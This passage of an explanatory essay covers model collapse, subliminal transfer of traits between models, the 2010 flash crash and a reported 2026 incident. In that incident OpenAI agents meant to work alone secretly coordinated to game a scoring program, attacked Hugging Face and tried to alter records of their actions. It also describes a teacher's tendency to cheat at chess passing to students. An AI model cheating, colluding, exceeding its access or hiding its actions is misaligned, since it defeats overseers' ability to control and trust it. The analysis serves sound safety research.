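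Suppose new models bring ten unexpected abilities a year, and researchers can find and explain twelve, so they keep up. If progress doubles in speed but the researchers work at the same pace, twenty appear each year, and the number that nobody has explained grows by eight a year. The abilities are no harder to understand than before, but people would increasingly meet them in use before anyone had studied them. Believers could then argue, without premise 5, for a version of their conclusion in which people *could* anticipate the new abilities but wouldn't do so in time.

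Sceptics can reply that AI will speed up testing as well. If it helps testers as much as developers, the researchers in this example could explain twenty-four abilities a year and still keep up. Whether that happens depends partly on who has access to the models. The Indian Express reports that METR examined data on three Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic hadn't released them, so most outside researchers couldn't study them. Anthropic could, but the tests it used to judge how much its models could speed up research had stopped registering improvements in August.

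## Loops through training data and between AI systems

Anthropic's staff deliberately use Claude to improve Claude, but AI systems also affect each other without anyone planning it. Later models learn from text that earlier models wrote and that ended up on the web. Programs running side by side also respond to one another, which can cause surprises within seconds and without any training.

### Copies of copies

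*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74 percent of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI has written or altered. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that when each model learns from the output of the one before, the models first lose the rare parts of the original data and later most of its variety, a process researchers call model collapse.

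A loop through training data can reduce variation even without language or a neural network. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people and fits a normal (bell-shaped) curve to them, using their average and their variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. A computer then draws 100 new heights from the curve, the researcher fits a new curve to those, and the process repeats. The heights in each sample tend to lie slightly closer to their own average than to the average of the curve they came from, so each new curve's variance is on average 1 percent smaller than the last one's. After *k* generations the expected variance is 0.99ᵏ of the original, which is 90 percent after 10 generations and 37 percent after 100.

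Rare cases disappear much faster than the variance shrinks. If heights originally averaged 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, one person in 44 was taller than 190 cm. If the variance fell to 37 percent of its original value and the average stayed the same, only about one in 2,100 would be.

Statisticians can correct the 1 percent error by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they calculate the variance. The expected variance then stays constant, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up. After 100 generations, a typical run would have about 36 percent of the original variance with the correction and 13 percent without it.

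*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the result of a single run matters more than the average, because developers can't afford to repeat the whole process many times. Single runs vary a lot. Even without the correction, about 8 percent of them would have more variance after 100 generations than at the start.

Suresh's team found that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so collapse is slow when there is plenty of data. In a very simple model that learns only how often each word occurs, a word that appeared 100 times in the original text has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving 100 generations, while a word that appeared once has only a few percent chance.

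Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it write a new version of that text, trained the next model on the result, and repeated the process. Later models wrote more and more text that the first model rated as likely, so their typical output became easier to predict, but they also made errors that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the real text in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

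### Keeping the real data

In those experiments, the researchers threw away most or all of the real text after each generation. Developers usually add new data to what they already have. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches by training small language models on simple children's stories. When the stories generated by each model replaced the earlier ones, the loss on the original stories rose. When the researchers kept all the earlier stories and added the new ones, the loss stayed the same or fell.

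They also proved a version of this for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to data. If each generation trains only on the latest output, every generation adds the same amount of squared error. If all the data accumulates, the new output at generation *i* is 1/*i* of the total, so its random errors add 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first generation's. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the total added error stays below 1.65 times what the first generation adds.

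| Data used by each generation | Error after 10 generations (first = 1) | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest output, always the same amount | 10 | 100 |
| Only the latest output, in growing amounts | about 2.9 | about 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the real data | at most 1.55 | at most 1.64 |

Even when data accumulated, the error in models that generate pictures of faces still rose slowly, and small details such as glasses disappeared.

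Theorists have reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as real data shrinks to a vanishing share of the training data. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast, although only in artificial examples. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that a model can stop improving as it gets more data if as little as 0.1 percent of that data is model-written.

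Part of the disagreement over model collapse is about its definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some require a model to get worse without limit, while others require only that extra data helps less than it should. In one experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, but another team cited the same graph as evidence that collapse could be avoided.

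Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, but that the loss of rare material is a real danger. Schaeffer also helped write the paper on accumulating data, so this isn't an independent assessment of that paper. But the conclusion fits Shumailov's own result when a tenth of the real text was kept.

Losing rare training material matters for forecasts of which abilities a model will have. A skill that only a few pages in a million demonstrate would be among the first to disappear, and the model's average prediction error would barely change.

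### Checking the output

Developers can also check a model's output before they train on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 500 images of handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on images it had generated. Without checks, the images became badly distorted. When a checker removed the poor ones each time, the final images looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

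The improvement comes from information the checker supplies. Yi and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the model's estimate eventually converges to the checker's. Suppose the true average height is 170 cm, but the checker uses 172 and rejects samples too far from that. A model that starts with an estimate of 178 will improve until it reaches about 172, but one that starts at 170.5 will get worse as it moves toward 172. A program that checks proofs doesn't have this kind of bias, but a language model that judges essays probably does.

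Checks don't have to happen at every step if the original source is good. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other. A model's collapse depends on whether unreliable data can reach it through the network, so a model trained entirely on another's output can avoid collapse if that other model had stable sources.

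*It's All Training* (2026) reports a larger-scale attempt at this. Researchers at the AI company Pleias and several universities used models to turn about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. A model with about 600 million parameters, trained only on this text, came within 5 percentage points of a similar-sized model from Alibaba on multiple-choice tests. Two models of the same design, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational documents, scored 11 to 17 points lower, even after extra training in answering questions. The Pleias model did much worse on tests of broad knowledge because its facts came from a limited set of articles.

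In these experiments, the data loop gave a small model abilities that people or larger models already had. The facts came from Wikipedia, and the examples of reasoning came originally from a leading language model. The loop can therefore spread abilities cheaply, but the experiments give little reason to expect it to create new ones by itself.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A checker can remove only what it recognises. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that doesn't mention the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

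1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

In Cloud's experiments, the trait passed between copies of the same original model but not between different models, such as GPT-4.1 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. This is probably because a network uses the same parameters for many things. The instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. Training an identical network to pick those numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. In a network with different parameters, the same training needn't have these side effects.

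Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They used a common method that leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. The trait passed on best when this set was intermediate in size, and it disappeared when they trained the whole network. The effect also depended on the standing instructions given to the student. One student's chance of mentioning wolves rose from 9 to 50 percent when the test used the same instructions as the training, but only to 13 percent when the test used none.

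In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found subliminal learning under wider conditions. With a much smaller model, they passed on a preference even when they trained the whole network. They also tested teachers and students that differed in their random starting values or in the order of their pretraining data. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did. The comparison students were trained on numbers from an ordinary model.

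| What teacher and student shared | Students above every comparison | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Starting values only | 47% | 6 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 2 points |
| Neither | 19% | 1 point |

So models don't need a shared origin, but transfer is far weaker without one.

Forecasters need to know which traits will pass from teacher to student, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a partial answer. Researchers can often push a model towards a trait by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Traits they couldn't produce this way, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, didn't pass to students either. But Tang and colleagues found that measuring how well this method produced a trait added no information once they knew how strong the teacher's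 preference was. Even that strength wasn't enough to predict the outcome. Teachers that learned a preference from sentences at the start of documents were about as biased as those that learned it from sentences at the end, but they passed on much less of it.

In October 2026, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues reported in *Beyond Owls* that a teacher model can pass on abilities to a student model, as well as preferences such as a love of cats. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words with 95 percent accuracy. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27 to 60 percent.

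They also used a task that no model could have seen before, which was to predict the outputs of a small network they had created with random parameters. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text predicted 38 percent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher and 27 percent for a straight-line formula. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible words. A student that saw only the words the teacher had written did no better than always guessing the average.

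In another experiment, a teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at a computer chess game that it couldn't win fairly. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model.

The students never matched their teachers, so subliminal learning hasn't produced an ability that no earlier model had. But it makes the student's traits harder to predict. A developer could read every line of the training data and find nothing about chess or cheating. Testing the teacher would help if the developer knew which traits to test for.

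### The flash crash

Programs that never learn from each other can still together produce results that none of them was built to produce. On 6 May 2010, US share indices, already down more than 4 percent, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then rebounded, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the responsible US regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

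An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. If 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the program would offer 900 in the next, and if 30,000 were traded, it would offer 2,700.

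High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The volume looked like strong demand, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts. More volume made the selling program sell faster, which gave the other programs more contracts to resell. Trading in the contracts then paused automatically for five seconds, and their price began to recover.

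In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko and Kyle found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Someone who had tested one of the traders' programs beforehand would have seen the same behaviour as on the day of the crash, and would not have found it alarming.

The programs were one of several causes, and Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the regulators, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and buyers were becoming scarce before the large sale began. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the disruption to other markets within minutes.

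None of the programs gained a new ability that day; they bought and sold as usual. People could have foreseen that automated selling might cause a crash, but not that it would happen at 2:45 that afternoon.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Unlike trading programs, which follow fairly simple rules, language-model agents can write to each other, make plans and divide up work. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of these agents on a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face that Pachocki later described.

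Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to make the scoring program pass them anyway, and the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how that program worked. They believed it would check for cheating, but METR understands that OpenAI had never added such a check. Someone who knew exactly how the scoring worked would therefore have had no reason to expect most of this activity.

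Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the group and sent over a thousand messages. One agent became a coordinator and gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of the work. Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

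In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, lists five things she was wrong about before seeing the evidence: the number of agents, the amount of communication, the purpose of the attack, the agents' willingness to help each other, and their efforts to alter records of their actions. The typical publicly known case of cheating from six months earlier involved a single agent changing a test so that it would pass.

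Her surprise is some evidence that the behaviour was hard to anticipate, since she studies this kind of risk professionally. But the behaviour had some precedent. Greenblatt (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Anyone who knew that could have expected more communication, though perhaps not on this scale.

The incident is better evidence that agents can combine known abilities in a new way than that they developed a new kind of ability. People already knew that such agents could find weaknesses in software, write clear messages and split a project into parts. As a group, the agents could still do something new with these skills. Similarly, a company's staff can build an aircraft even though no employee could build one alone, and a list of each person's skills wouldn't show whether they could work together.

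The finer details, such as what share of messages concerned each project, are less certain than the basic account. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long transcripts to study, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR calls often unreliable. They were also missing a small part of the communication.

### What tests of single systems miss

Developers usually test one agent at a time, which can miss rare discoveries that spread. Suppose one agent in a thousand would find a certain way to cheat. A developer who tests 100 separate agents has a 90 percent chance of seeing none do it, but among 1,200 agents there is a 70 percent chance that at least one will. If the agents can communicate, the discovery soon helps all of them, whereas in isolation it helps only the agent that made it. Greenblatt reports that in the July incident, one agent worked out a way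 to get data from Hugging Face, and hundreds were using it within hours.

Scores for single agents can also be misleading. An agent that ends its run early to give the others information looks like one that failed. Thousands of such results could make the agents seem not very capable even though the group was making progress.

Tests of groups would catch some of this, but only if the groups are large enough. Suppose each agent that joins a message board has a 0.1 percent chance of drawing in any other given agent. In a test with 100 agents, each one draws in about 0.1 others, so *g* is 0.1 and a group that starts with one agent grows to only about 1.1 on average. With 1,200 agents, *g* starts at 1.2, and the group can grow to about 375 before too few others are left to draw in. A developer who ran only the smaller test would see no sign of this growth.

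METR wants independent researchers to investigate incidents like this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that they would ask whether copies of a model had colluded, whether the behaviour had appeared suddenly, and whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged it. If investigators traced the cooperation to something in training, developers could check their next model's training for the same cause before running thousands of copies. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas the agents went from a first message to an attack in about three days.
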